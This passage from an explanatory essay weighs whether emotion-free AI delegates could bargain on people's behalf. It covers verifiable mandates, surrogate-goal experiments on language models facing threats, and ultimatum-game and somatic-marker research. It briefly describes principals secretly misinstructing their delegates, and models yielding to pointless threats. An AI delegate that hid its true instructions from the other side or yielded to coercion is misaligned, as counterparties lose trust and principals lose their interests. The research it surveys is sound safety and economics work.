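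Frank relied on guilt to sustain cooperation, whereas here it is sustained by comparing the text of two programs. The landlord's program could similarly read that the tenant's program rejects everything under $333, and offer $333. Requiring an exact match is fragile, because two programs that behave identically can differ by a comma. The method also requires each side to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. Reading the parameters of a large language model doesn't reveal what it will accept, so the tenant would do better to enforce the $333 minimum with a few lines of ordinary code that check the model's decisions.

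A delegate could prove certain facts about its code without showing all of it. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's pricing agent and a buyer's purchasing agent that do this. One proof shows what the principal authorized, another shows which kinds of data went into the decision, and a third shows that the committed rule produced the offer. If a claim depends on all three, their coverage multiplies, so three proofs that each cover 90% of what is in dispute together cover about 73%. Xie predicts that principals who can't check the other side will give their own agents rigid instructions, and that better proof will let them allow more discretion.

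Two agents can prove that they follow the same fair rule and still fail to reach a deal. Suppose both principals want the buyer to keep a fifth of a product's value. The seller's agent estimates the value at $1,000 and asks $800. The buyer's agent estimates it at $900 and can pay at most $720 under the rule, so there is no sale.

Xie's purchasing agent can also keep a record that works something like a grudge. If the seller asks for more than the buyer's limit, the agent records the excess, even when it rejects the offer, and becomes less likely to accept future offers. The record fades with time. Xie calls it "an economic state rather than a software emotion". Human grudges can cost sellers money. In a field experiment by Anderson and Simester that Xie cites, customers who had recently paid more for an item and then saw it heavily discounted ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months. When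 people deal with each other repeatedly, a record like the agent's might therefore partly replace resentment. It can't help the tenant, who will never deal with this landlord again.

Common standards for AI agents do not yet supply such guarantees. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) points out that Agent2Agent, a protocol which more than 150 organizations have adopted, specifies how agents find each other and exchange messages but does not ensure that the resulting negotiation is efficient or resistant to manipulation. The paper proposes a software layer that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before it reaches the other side. In the paper's trials, this made outcomes less variable. Such a layer could also enforce a floor, but the landlord would have to trust whoever runs it.

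### Delegates that look angry

A landlord who answers his own email probably won't examine a cryptographic proof, so a delegate might try to convince him by acting angry instead. Studies of scripted angry messages by van Kleef and his colleagues suggest this could work, but their participants believed another person had written the messages.

Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch (2011) told participants that they were negotiating with a computer, which expressed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in text or on a virtual face. People still conceded more to the angry version than to the happy one. The same researchers got a less encouraging result in a later experiment, *Humans versus Computers* (2015). Participants who thought a person controlled the virtual face conceded more when it showed anger, but anger had little effect on those who thought a program controlled it.

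The weak result is easy to explain if people give in to anger because they think the opponent has reached his limit. A programmer can put the same scowl on a delegate that will accept $1 and on one that will hold out for $400, so the landlord learns more from a floor he can verify than from a scowl. Even a convincing imitation might not help much, since people instructed to show anger gained nothing extra when Jang and Bottom had them negotiate for real money.

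### When both sides commit

Delegates don't remove the danger that Schelling saw in commitment, which is that both sides can try it. If the tenant and the landlord each tell a delegate to get at least $667 of the $1,000, no offer satisfies both. John Nash studied games of this kind, in which two players make demands independently and get nothing if the demands are incompatible (Güth and Kocher, 2013, *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*).

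To see why both might take the risk, suppose each principal must demand either $667 or $333 without knowing the other's choice. If both demand $333, they split the remainder equally.

| | Landlord demands $667 | Landlord demands $333 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tenant demands $667** | Both get nothing | Tenant $667, landlord $333 |
| **Tenant demands $333** | Tenant $333, landlord $667 | $500 each |

If the tenant is sure that the landlord will demand $667, she should demand $333. If she is sure he will demand $333, she should demand $667. Let *q* be the probability that he demands $667. Her two options are equally good when

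667(1 − *q*) = 333*q* + 500(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 1/3. The landlord's position is the same, so there is an equilibrium in which each makes the high demand a third of the time. They then clash one time in nine and average about $444 each, although they could have had $500.

People did better in a third version of Chlaß and Miettinen's game, in which both players announced binding minimums at the same time. Proposers had nothing to gain from committing, since they could wait for the responder's minimum and match it. They committed anyway, but by the final rounds almost everyone on both sides was demanding €5 or €6, and hardly any deals failed. An equal split was an obvious meeting point for two strangers dividing a sum that neither had earned, but a tenant who thinks the whole deposit is hers won't see $500 that way.

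Programs that read each other could also avoid the clash. Two programs might both contain the rule "split equally with any program that has this rule, and otherwise demand $667". But they could instead contain a rule that gives the landlord $667 whenever the two meet. If the tenant's only alternative is a clash, she does better by accepting $333. Program equilibrium can make many divisions stable, but it doesn't determine which one the parties reach.

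### Making a clash less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to reduce the damage in 2022 without first settling who should get what. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. They look for changes that do this however the delegates would have bargained, and call them safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, put the idea in terms of programs. Let **p** be the pair of programs that the principals would have used, and let **f** be a rule that replaces them with another pair. The rule is a safe Pareto improvement if

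*u*ᵢ(**f**(**p**)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(**p**) for every pair **p** and each principal *i*

where *u*ᵢ is how well principal *i* does.

Suppose an arbitrator would charge $200 to end a deadlock over the deposit and divide the remaining $800 equally. The tenant and landlord might agree to use him whenever their delegates clash, so that each gets $400 instead of nothing. But if they tell their delegates about this, both delegates will demand $667 every time. A delegate who demands $667 now gets $400 instead of $333 if the other makes the same demand, and still gets $667 instead of $500 if the other makes the low one. Each principal therefore ends up with $400, less than the $444 they averaged before the agreement.

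The solution is to have the delegates bargain as though a clash still left both sides with nothing. They then make the same demands and clash just as often as before, but a clash costs $200 instead of $1,000. Each principal's average rises from $444 to about $489. Neither principal needs to know how often the delegates will clash or which of them has the stronger position, because the outcome changes only when the delegates clash, and then both principals gain.

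Each principal would now like to cheat by secretly telling their delegate that a clash is really worth $400. The arrangement therefore needs the same conditions as the $333 floor: each side must be able to check the other's instructions, and the delegates can return to the original game if the instructions don't match. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a related method called renegotiation, in which programs work out what the original programs would have done and, if the result would be wasteful, replace it with one that is better for both.

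Surrogate goals apply the idea to threats. Suppose the landlord says that unless the tenant accepts $200, he will spend $100 on a campaign to damage her reputation with other landlords. She can instruct her delegate to take a threat by the landlord to burn $100 of his own money just as seriously. The landlord can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If the delegate refuses and the landlord carries out this threat, the tenant's reputation is unharmed.

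The landlord has to believe that the delegate will respond to both threats the same way. Even then, he has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The tenant could give him a reason by making the delegate slightly less willing to yield to threats against her reputation, but a landlord who hadn't heard about the surrogate goal would then meet more resistance than she wanted.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can follow such a policy. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared how often models gave in to each. Explaining the policy in a prompt worked poorly. A three-step procedure, with a separate model call for each step, worked much better. The first call detected a threat to burn money, the second rewrote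 it as the ordinary threat, and the third responded to the rewritten version without knowing about the policy. Training a model on suitable examples was about as good at matching responses to the two kinds of threat, but it had more side effects. When money was burning but nobody was making a threat, the trained models changed their behavior by about 9%, compared with 1% to 5% for the three-step procedure.

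These were older models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3, and some gave in to pointless threats about as often as real ones until the researchers added instructions against it. The experiment tested only the target's response, not whether people or programs that make threats would switch to the harmless kind. But it suggests that a delegate might be able to respond to a threat to burn a banknote as it would to a threat against someone's good name, even though a person can't decide to be equally upset by both.

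### Where the number comes from

The replacement claim holds up well for commitment when the other side can check the delegate's mandate and can't get around it. The delegate can then refuse without anger, and it loses fewer deals than a person whose temper the landlord has to guess at. But this doesn't explain why the floor should be $333.

That number came from how much the tenant minded the landlord getting more than she did. But a delegate that cared only about her money would demand $999 if it could bind itself before a purely self-interested landlord made his offer. If it expected the landlord to resent such a demand, it would ask for less, perhaps about half. If it learned of the dispute only after his final offer of $200, it would accept, because committing then could not change the offer.

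The tenant might want something else in each case. She might think $999 is greedy because she did some of the damage, or prefer $150 and an apology to $333 without one. She might refuse the $200 even though nobody will ever know. Xie notes that no proof can show that a mandate matches wishes the principal never expressed. Before a delegate can commit to the right position for her, somebody has to find out what she objects to when she refuses the money.

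## What people express when they reject an unfair offer

Like the tenant, people in experiments have been refusing money since Werner Güth and two of his students ran the first ultimatum game. Experimenters still disagree about why, and the reason matters when building a delegate for her. She may want other landlords to take her seriously, which is a benefit the delegate can weigh like any other. But if she refuses because she can't bear to accept this landlord's terms in silence, the delegate may be able to take the $200 and object to the terms on her behalf.

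### How often people refuse

Güth and Kocher recall that Güth funded his first experiments with a grant of 1,000 German marks, obtained through a workshop in 1977. In each pair of players, a proposer offered a responder a share of 4 or 10 marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split and the average offer was 37%. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. When they played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

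*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the pot and responders rejected 16% of offers. The rejection rate is low partly because few proposers risk a low offer. Responders reject offers of around 20%, like the landlord's, about half the time, according to *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* (Xiao and Houser). Güth and Kocher report that acceptance soon approaches zero as offers fall below that. Given these rates, a proposer who cares only about money earns the most by offering 40% or 50%.

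A delegate that takes any positive offer would therefore accept offers its principal would reject in about half of cases like the tenant's. But these experiments usually involve small sums. The median pot in Oosterbeek and colleagues' sample was $10, and giving up $2 to make a point costs little.

People become less willing to refuse an unfair offer as the amount of money at stake rises, though it has to rise a lot. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015) summarizes an experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran in Indian villages, where the largest pot was 1,000 times the smallest. They worded the game to encourage proposers to make unfair offers, because there might otherwise have been too few to study. With about a month's income at stake, responders still rejected more than a quarter of the offers. With about a year's income at stake, they rejected one offer in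 24. The tenant's $1,000 is probably closer to a month's income than to a year's, so her refusal would be unusual but not bizarre.

Which offers people find insulting also depends on where they live. *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (Henrich, 2000) reports that proposers among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered only 26% on average. In two Fijian villages, most responders were willing to accept offers of zero, as Henrich and Henrich report in *Fairness Without Punishment*. In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly rejected offers of more than half. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* suggests that they disliked the inequality even when it favored them, or didn't want to owe a debt they might struggle to repay.

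In an overview of experiments in small-scale societies, Henrich (2004) links such differences to how people deal with each other in everyday life. Oosterbeek and colleagues, whose data come mostly from students, also found that responders differ between regions, but standard measures of national culture explained almost none of the variation. So a delegate can't use its principal's country to determine the lowest offer the principal would accept.

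People's sense of a fair share also depends on where the money came from. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much as responders. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders typically got about a third. In most experiments, though, the pot is a gift from the experimenter, and neither player has a better claim to it. The tenant paid the deposit herself, so an offer of 20% may well anger her more than it would anger a student in a laboratory.

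### Four explanations

Researchers have explained refusals in at least four ways:

- *Reputation.* The responder wants others to know that she can't be pushed around.
- *Inequality.* She dislikes ending up with less than the proposer, however that came about.
- *Intentions.* She is paying the proposer back for trying to take advantage of her.
- *Humiliation.* She won't take part in an exchange that treats her as someone who will put up with anything.

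A single refusal can express all of these motives. The tenant may want the landlord to suffer for lying about the floor and also feel that signing would be degrading. To tell the motives apart, experimenters change the game so that refusing can no longer serve one of them, then count how many people still refuse.

### When nobody will know

Most ultimatum games are anonymous and last one round, so a refusal shouldn't affect anybody's reputation. People might still behave as though it could, out of habit or because the experimenter is watching.

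The impunity game helps to separate the motives for refusing, because a responder who refuses loses their own share while the proposer keeps theirs. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) reports that many people refused even though the proposer would never learn of it, and that about twice as many refused in the ordinary ultimatum game. The paper concludes that neither a wish to retaliate against the proposer nor a dislike of inequality can explain the private refusals.

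Their participants may still have felt observed. An experimenter collected each person's envelope and later returned it, so participants could suspect that the experimenter knew what they had decided. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, removed this possibility. They recruited 427 students in Hefei, China. One at a time, each student took an envelope from a box and carried it into a cubicle. For most of them, it contained 2 yuan and a note saying that a proposer had kept 8. The student took the money or left it, sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. In some sessions an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. (There were no real proposers, though the students believed there were.)

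| Experiment | Ultimatum game | Impunity game, proposer learns of refusal | Impunity game, proposer never learns | Impunity game, nobody can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi and colleagues | 60–70% | 30–40% | similar | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues | not tested | 53–59% | 58% | 31% |
| Buskens and colleagues | 33% | not tested | 6.5% | not tested |

In Hefei, more than half of the students refused the offer when only the experimenter or only the absent proposer would know. When nobody could find out, 31% still refused. Concern about how one looks therefore seems to matter, even among strangers who will never meet again. Ma and colleagues attribute the refusals made without a witness to negative emotions. They inferred this by ruling out reputation and did not measure what anyone felt.

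The study in the last row of the table points the other way. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) used real proposers, who chose between an equal split and one that gave them 80%. Proposers didn't know whether a refusal would cost them their share, so they couldn't tailor their offers to the game. Responders rejected a third of the unfair offers when refusing cost the proposer his share, and almost none in the impunity game, where it didn't. Yet they reported more anger in the impunity game, averaging 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4.

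It isn't clear why so few of these responders refused. Yamagishi and colleagues had attributed a similar earlier result to instructions that avoided the words "accept" and "reject", but Buskens and colleagues used those words. Repetition may be part of the answer. The responders in the study by Buskens and colleagues played 24 rounds of each game, whereas the students in Hefei decided about real money once. Someone might leave 2 yuan in an envelope as a gesture to herself, but grow tired of doing so 24 times.

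An emotion-free delegate would refuse the $200 if word of the refusal would bring the tenant better offers from other landlords, but it would ignore the benefit to other tenants. Reuben and van Winden studied a related game in which proposers take money from responders. Proposers who took an amount they considered unfair felt more shame and guilt, particularly if the responder punished them, and these feelings led them to claim less afterwards. If that carries over to landlords, whoever rents the flat next gains from the tenant's refusal. A delegate might protect that person and still take the $200 by posting an accurate review, provided the settlement doesn't forbid it.

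### The same split with different alternatives

Dislike of inequality looks like the simplest explanation of the tenant's refusal, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula makes that explanation precise enough to test. Suppose the proposer offers 2 points from a pot of 10. Accepting would leave him 6 points ahead, so it is worth 2 − 6*a* to the responder, where *a* is how much she minds each point of his lead. She refuses if *a* is greater than one third. The calculation does not depend on what else the proposer could have done.

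Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether responders' decisions depend on what else the proposer could have offered. They gave the proposer only two options, one of which was always 8 points for himself and 2 for the responder. According to Knowt's study guide *The Ultimatum Game*, 44.4% of responders rejected the offer of 2 when the proposer could have split the points equally, compared with 27% when his only alternative was to keep 2 and give away 8.

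The formula predicted that the two rates would be the same. But at least 17 in every 100 responders refused 2 points from someone who had passed up an equal split, yet would have taken 2 points from someone whose only other choice was to be extremely generous. Since the offer was the same in both cases, these responders were also reacting to what the choice revealed about the proposer.

The village experiment also counts against the formula. Under the formula, a responder's minimum acceptable offer is a fixed fraction of the pot, whether the pot is a day's pay or a year's. Proposers offered smaller shares as the stakes rose, so rejections should have become more common. Instead, they nearly disappeared at the highest stakes. The villagers seem to have tolerated an unequal split once the offer was worth enough money.

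Dislike of inequality probably still explains some refusals. More than a quarter of responders turned down the offer of 2 even when the proposer's alternative was to keep only 2 himself, and few people would call him wicked for not choosing that. But *Understanding Social Preferences*, by Charness and Rabin, found that people in their experiments cared more about raising the total for everyone than about narrowing differences. It also found that people stop making sacrifices for someone who won't make any, and sometimes punish him. A refusal in the ultimatum game destroys the whole pot, which fits punishment much better than a general concern for others' welfare.

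Someone who wants to punish an unfair person doesn't necessarily want to reward a kind one, either. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* disputes the common view that both desires come from a single preference for fairness. So a delegate that learned from the tenant's generosity toward a good landlord might misjudge how she would treat a bad one.

A delegate has to handle an objection to inequality differently from an objection to intentions. If the tenant minds only that the landlord gets $600 more than she does, an emotion-free delegate that takes the $200 leaves her worse off by her own ranking. A letter of complaint wouldn't make up for this, because the gap would remain. The delegate would have to know how much she minds the gap and take that into account.

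If the tenant is angry about the landlord's intentions, facts can change her mind. One landlord has a flooring company's bill for $800 and sincerely believes she caused the damage. Another has no bill, has told the same story to his last three tenants, and counts on people giving up. Both offer $200. An emotion-free delegate has no reason to treat the offers differently, so it lets the dishonest landlord keep his profit. But asking for the bill takes little effort. If the landlord produces it, the tenant may stop being angry, much as responders were more willing to forgive an offer of 2 when the proposer had a decent excuse. If he can't, the delegate could report him to a housing authority, which would punish him without making her give up the $200.

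### Refusing to go along with an insult

A low offer can be insulting because of what it implies about the responder. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* points out that a proposer makes a low offer only if he thinks the responder is likely to accept it. So when the landlord offers $200, the tenant can see what he thinks she will put up with, and she would prove him right by accepting.

Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan developed this idea in a 1996 paper on anger and spite in the ultimatum game, proposing that a low offer wounds the responder's pride and that she rejects it out of anger. In their experiments, responders' anger explained rejections better than how unfair they thought the offer was. This difference matters for a delegate because a person can calmly agree that an offer is unfair and still accept it.

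The evidence from impunity games fits this explanation best. Someone who leaves 2 yuan in a sealed envelope has only refused to take part in the exchange. She hasn't reduced inequality, punished anybody or impressed a witness. Yamagishi and colleagues describe this as preserving integrity. They argue that anger or moral disgust leads people to disregard the immediate consequences and act as they would in public.

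Some refusals in Hefei are difficult to explain as wounded pride, however. The students also filled in a questionnaire about every possible split. Among those who answered anonymously, 36% said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10, but 26% said they would refuse 9 out of 10, and nearly 8% would refuse an equal split. Those who would refuse 9 may have found it embarrassing to take so much from a stranger, as some responders in Papua New Guinea may have, or they may not have been taking imaginary money seriously. Either way, not everyone who refuses an unfair offer in private is angry about being cheated.

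When a delegate accepts the $200 in her name, the tenant may feel that this is no better than signing herself, especially if she finds out only when the money arrives. The volunteers in the study by Civai and colleagues rejected low offers for a stranger about as often as for themselves, so they apparently thought that a representative should sometimes refuse on another person's behalf. But a person can take money without agreeing with the other side's opinion of them. Lawyers often write settlements in which one party pays and neither admits fault. The tenant's delegate could similarly take the $200 while stating that she did not damage the floor, considers the offer unfair, and is settling only to avoid the cost of a dispute.

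### Complaining instead of refusing

Xiao and Houser tested whether a complaint can replace a refusal. Pairs of students at George Mason University split $20. In the ordinary version, a responder could only accept or reject the proposer's offer. In the other, she could also write him a message, which he received with her decision. The message couldn't improve the offer, because he had already made it and the two never played again. Proposers knew they might get a message, but they made similar offers in both versions.

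When the offer was $4 or less, responders who couldn't send the proposer a message rejected it in 12 of 20 cases, while those who could rejected it in 6 of 19. Independent readers classed 15 of those 19 responders' messages as negative. Many people complained but still took the money. One who accepted $4 wrote, "Thanks For Nothing." Another told the proposer, "You are lucky I'm broke!" A third called the proposer selfish and said she would rather get nothing, but she also accepted.

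The refusers also wrote messages. One began, "Sorry, I'm a person too," and complained that the proposer had "decided you are obviously better than I am". This closely matches the humiliation explanation. Xiao and Houser suggest that a responder may fear that the proposer will read her acceptance as agreement that she is inferior, and that a message lets her deny it. They also allow for simpler explanations, such as that writing may make people feel better or that an angry note may be a satisfying punishment in itself.

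The numbers are small, and the difference is statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test. A few different decisions would have erased it. But neither a dislike of inequality nor a wish for a reputation among third parties would explain any difference, since the message left the money unchanged and only the proposer read it.

*Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why messages have an effect. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with an option to punish. If a participant cooperated and her partner defected, she lost 10 cents and the partner gained 20. She could then spend up to 9 cents to deduct ten times that amount from the partner. Before deciding whether to punish, some participants rated how unhappy and agitated they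 were on two picture scales, and the partner supposedly saw the ratings. In a second experiment, another group made the ratings privately.

Participants who communicated their feelings to the defector punished somewhat less. Those who expressed them only privately punished just as much as people who had no chance to express anything. Expressing feelings therefore seems to reduce punishment only when it reaches the person who caused them. Rating their feelings privately also made participants less cooperative and more willing to punish partners regardless of what those partners had done.

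The reduction in punishment was small, and Philippsen and colleagues conclude that communicating emotions doesn't come close to replacing it. The scales may be part of the reason, since pointing at a picture of an unhappy figure expresses less than telling someone he is greedy, which the students in Virginia could do in their own words. Punishment also cost little in Düsseldorf, so participants there had less reason to settle for a complaint than the students in Virginia, who had to turn down $4 out of $20 to punish.

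This suggests an easy procedure for the tenant's delegate. Before it accepts or refuses the offer, it can ask the tenant what she wants the landlord to hear and, if she agrees to accept, send that message with the acceptance. It should use her words or get her approval for its own, because responders in these experiments spoke for themselves and nobody tested whether a complaint works when a machine writes it. If the delegate listens sympathetically while she vents and then accepts $200 without passing on her complaint, her position would resemble that of the private-expression group, and she might end up angrier and no better represented.

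Some people will still want to refuse. In Virginia, nearly a third of responders who received a low offer wrote their message and still turned the money down. A delegate that always complains instead of refusing would get the wrong result for them.

### Anger and self-control

Defenders of the emotion-free delegate see the tenant's refusal as a lapse caused by anger, and several kinds of evidence do link refusals to emotion. In *The Influence of Emotion on Fairness-Related Decision Making*, people who had just watched a film clip that made them angry rejected more unfair offers than people who had watched a pleasant one.

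Brain and skin measurements both show stronger reactions to unfair offers from people than from a computer. In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned responders' brains as they received offers from both. Responders accepted unfair offers more readily from the computer, as de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch recount in *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region that researchers often associate with negative emotions, and responders with more of this activity tended to reject more offers. In 2006, Mascha van 't Wout and colleagues found that skin conductance rose after unfair offers from people but not after unfair offers from a computer.

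Replacing the human proposer with a computer removes the bad intentions, the inequality and the insult all at once, because a computer has no intentions for the responder to punish, no use for the money it keeps and no opinion of the responder. The comparison therefore doesn't single out one of these as the reason people reject unfair offers, but it does show that they don't reject small sums simply because they are small. A scan showing activity in the insula can't establish what a responder felt, because the insula is active during many experiences besides anger, including pain.

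People can also refuse without being aroused, as the volunteers who calmly rejected offers for a stranger did. Using electrodes on some responders' faces, Buskens and colleagues found that unfair offers made people frown, but that frowning didn't predict who would reject. A brain signal about a quarter of a second after the offer, which they interpret as a reaction to a violated expectation, was a better predictor.

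They conclude that preferences, not emotions, drive refusals, but acknowledge that the strength of an emotion may show how strong a preference is. The tenant's fury and her preference for getting nothing over taking $200 from this man may both explain her refusal, since both may come from caring how he treats her.

An experiment by Daria Knoch and colleagues, also from 2006, casts doubt on the idea that people reject unfair offers because their self-control lapses. The researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people control their impulses. When they disrupted the right side, responders accepted more low offers, even though they still judged those offers to be very unfair. If refusing were an angry impulse that this region normally restrains, the disruption should have made responders refuse more often.

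The cash seems to have been the temptation for these responders, and resisting it took self-control, as turning down a bribe does. An emotion-free delegate would be much like a responder whose right prefrontal cortex had been disrupted. It could correctly classify the landlord's offer as unfair, explain why in detail, and still accept it.

A refusal that takes self-control can still be unwise, since people can pursue foolish aims with discipline. The region that Knoch and colleagues disrupted also does more than restrain impulses, so the pulses may have weakened the connection between judgment and action in some other way. Patients with damage to a lower, more central part of the prefrontal cortex reject unfair offers more often than healthy people, so losing prefrontal function doesn't always make people accept them. But in Knoch's experiment, knowing that an offer was unfair was not enough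 to make people refuse it.

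## Whether feelings are needed to weigh options

The neurologist Antonio Damasio found a wider gap between knowing and acting in a patient he called Elliot, who had lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, because of a brain tumour. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes him under the initials E.V.R. He had a sound memory, got perfect scores on a standard test of flexible reasoning, and solved social and ethical problems presented in words as well as healthy people did. But in his own life he often decided against his interests and did not learn from his mistakes. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2005) reports that he could not plan for the future and chose unsuitable friends and business partners.

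Elliot and similar patients also had trouble expressing and feeling emotion. Since their intellect seemed intact, Damasio suspected that their trouble with emotion caused their bad decisions. If he was right, a delegate without emotions might, like Elliot, reason well about the landlord's offer and still be bad at deciding what to do about it.

### How a feeling could mark an option

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, proposes that bodily reactions learned from past outcomes label options as good or bad before a person has finished thinking about them. ("Somatic" means bodily.) Suppose the tenant once signed a settlement in a hurry and regretted it. On Damasio's account, the process would go like this:

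1. When she discovers what she has signed away, she feels sick. Her ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
2. Years later, another landlord wants a quick signature. She recalls the relevant facts, and at almost the same moment the stored link revives the old reaction. Her stomach may really tighten. Or her brain may bypass the body and reproduce only the pattern of activity that a tight stomach would cause, which Damasio calls the "as if" loop.
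3. This reaction marks signing as a bad option. She may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may influence her without her noticing.
4. She drops that option early and reasons carefully about the few that remain.

In this account, feelings therefore shorten the list of things to reason about but don't replace reasoning. Damasio argues that without them, options become "virtually equalized", and a person has to work through every combination of choice and outcome by logic. That is slow and error-prone, and some patients choose at random or on impulse instead.

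### Four decks of cards

Elliot did well on the existing laboratory tests, so Bechara and his colleagues designed one that he would fail. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player receives $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player doesn't know when the game will end. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
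|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

The decks that pay more per card lose money in the long run. Players can't easily calculate this as they go. The researchers asked people with excellent memories to keep track aloud, and even they could not give the net result for each deck.

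The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, drew repeatedly from A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. Elliot and the other patients with ventromedial damage avoided a deck for a few cards after a big loss, as healthy people do, but they kept going back to A and B. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain played normally, so brain injury in general wasn't the cause. Elliot did no better when he played again a month later, a day after that, and after six months.

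In 1996 the Iowa team added measurements of skin conductance. Healthy players began to sweat slightly more before drawing from a bad deck than from a good one. The patients reacted to wins and losses when they happened but never developed this response before drawing.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, then tested whether the warning comes before conscious knowledge. They repeatedly interrupted ten healthy players and six patients to ask what they knew and felt about the game. According to Dunn and colleagues, the healthy players began to sweat before bad choices, and to avoid them, while they still had no idea how the game worked. About three in ten healthy players played normally without ever working the game out, and half of the patients played badly even after working it out. The researchers concluded that without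 such unconscious biases, "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior".

### What the players knew

People often know more than they say when asked an open question, especially if they are still unsure. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore repeated the game with 20 students and a more detailed questionnaire. After the first 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, the students rated each deck, estimated its average result and the frequency and size of its penalties, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one.

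From the first round of questions onward, most students could identify one of the best decks. They identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were still exploring or enjoyed the risk. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice. Another 20 students answered the original open questions, and their results matched the significant findings of 1997. The earlier players may therefore have seemed ignorant because of the questions they were asked.

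Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. They judged each choice by what the player had seen so far, because the order of the cards is fixed and the $100 decks are ahead early in the game. Someone who has drawn eight cards from deck B has won $800 and lost nothing, so it is sensible for them to prefer that deck.

The Iowa team replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) that Maia and McClelland's experiment included no patients and no skin measurements. It therefore can't show whether a bodily warning came before or after the knowledge. Maia and McClelland had allowed that unconscious biases might still play a part, since players' being able to report a reason doesn't prove that they acted on it. But they had removed the best evidence that players make good choices before they know why.

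### Sweat and stubbornness

It isn't clear what the sweating means, either. In the original game, the bad decks also have larger swings in payoff. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who rearranged the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger swings. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks, but still chose them. Damasio's group suggested that the sweat now marked something attractive. That is possible, but players would then need some other signal to know whether to approach or stay away.

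Another explanation for the patients' failure is that they may have trouble giving up a choice that began well. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards so that the $100 decks no longer started with a run of wins, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. In a simpler game, which Edmund Rolls and colleagues ran in 1994, patients with damage in and around this area kept responding in the old way even though they could say that the rules had reversed. In both teams' research, the patients who had the most trouble adapting to such reversals also had the most trouble in daily life. Trouble adapting fits Elliot's case at least as well as a missing gut feeling does.

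Dunn and colleagues reviewed the evidence and called the hypothesis elegant but in need of more support "to remain tenable". Many healthy people play the game badly. In two studies they list from the Iowa laboratory, 31% and 37% of the healthy players scored in the range of the ventromedial patients, though most of them were presumably managing their lives. Above all, few experiments had altered people's bodily signals to see whether their choices changed, which is what a causal claim requires. The review did find reasonable evidence that the brain areas Damasio named take part in such decisions.

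Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and success at the game. Differences in sweating therefore account for about 5% of the differences in performance (0.22 squared). *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) re-tested the idea with changing odds and had mixed results. In one of its two studies, losses made players sweat more than gains did, while the other found the reverse.

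Defenders now tend to state the idea modestly. A 2025 review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, describes it as the view that emotion precedes and contributes to explicit knowledge, while reasoning still plays a part. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* adds that critics seem to assume somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning. But Damasio allowed for conscious markers from the start, so a feeling may still have helped a player make a choice she can explain.

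### Patients who invested well

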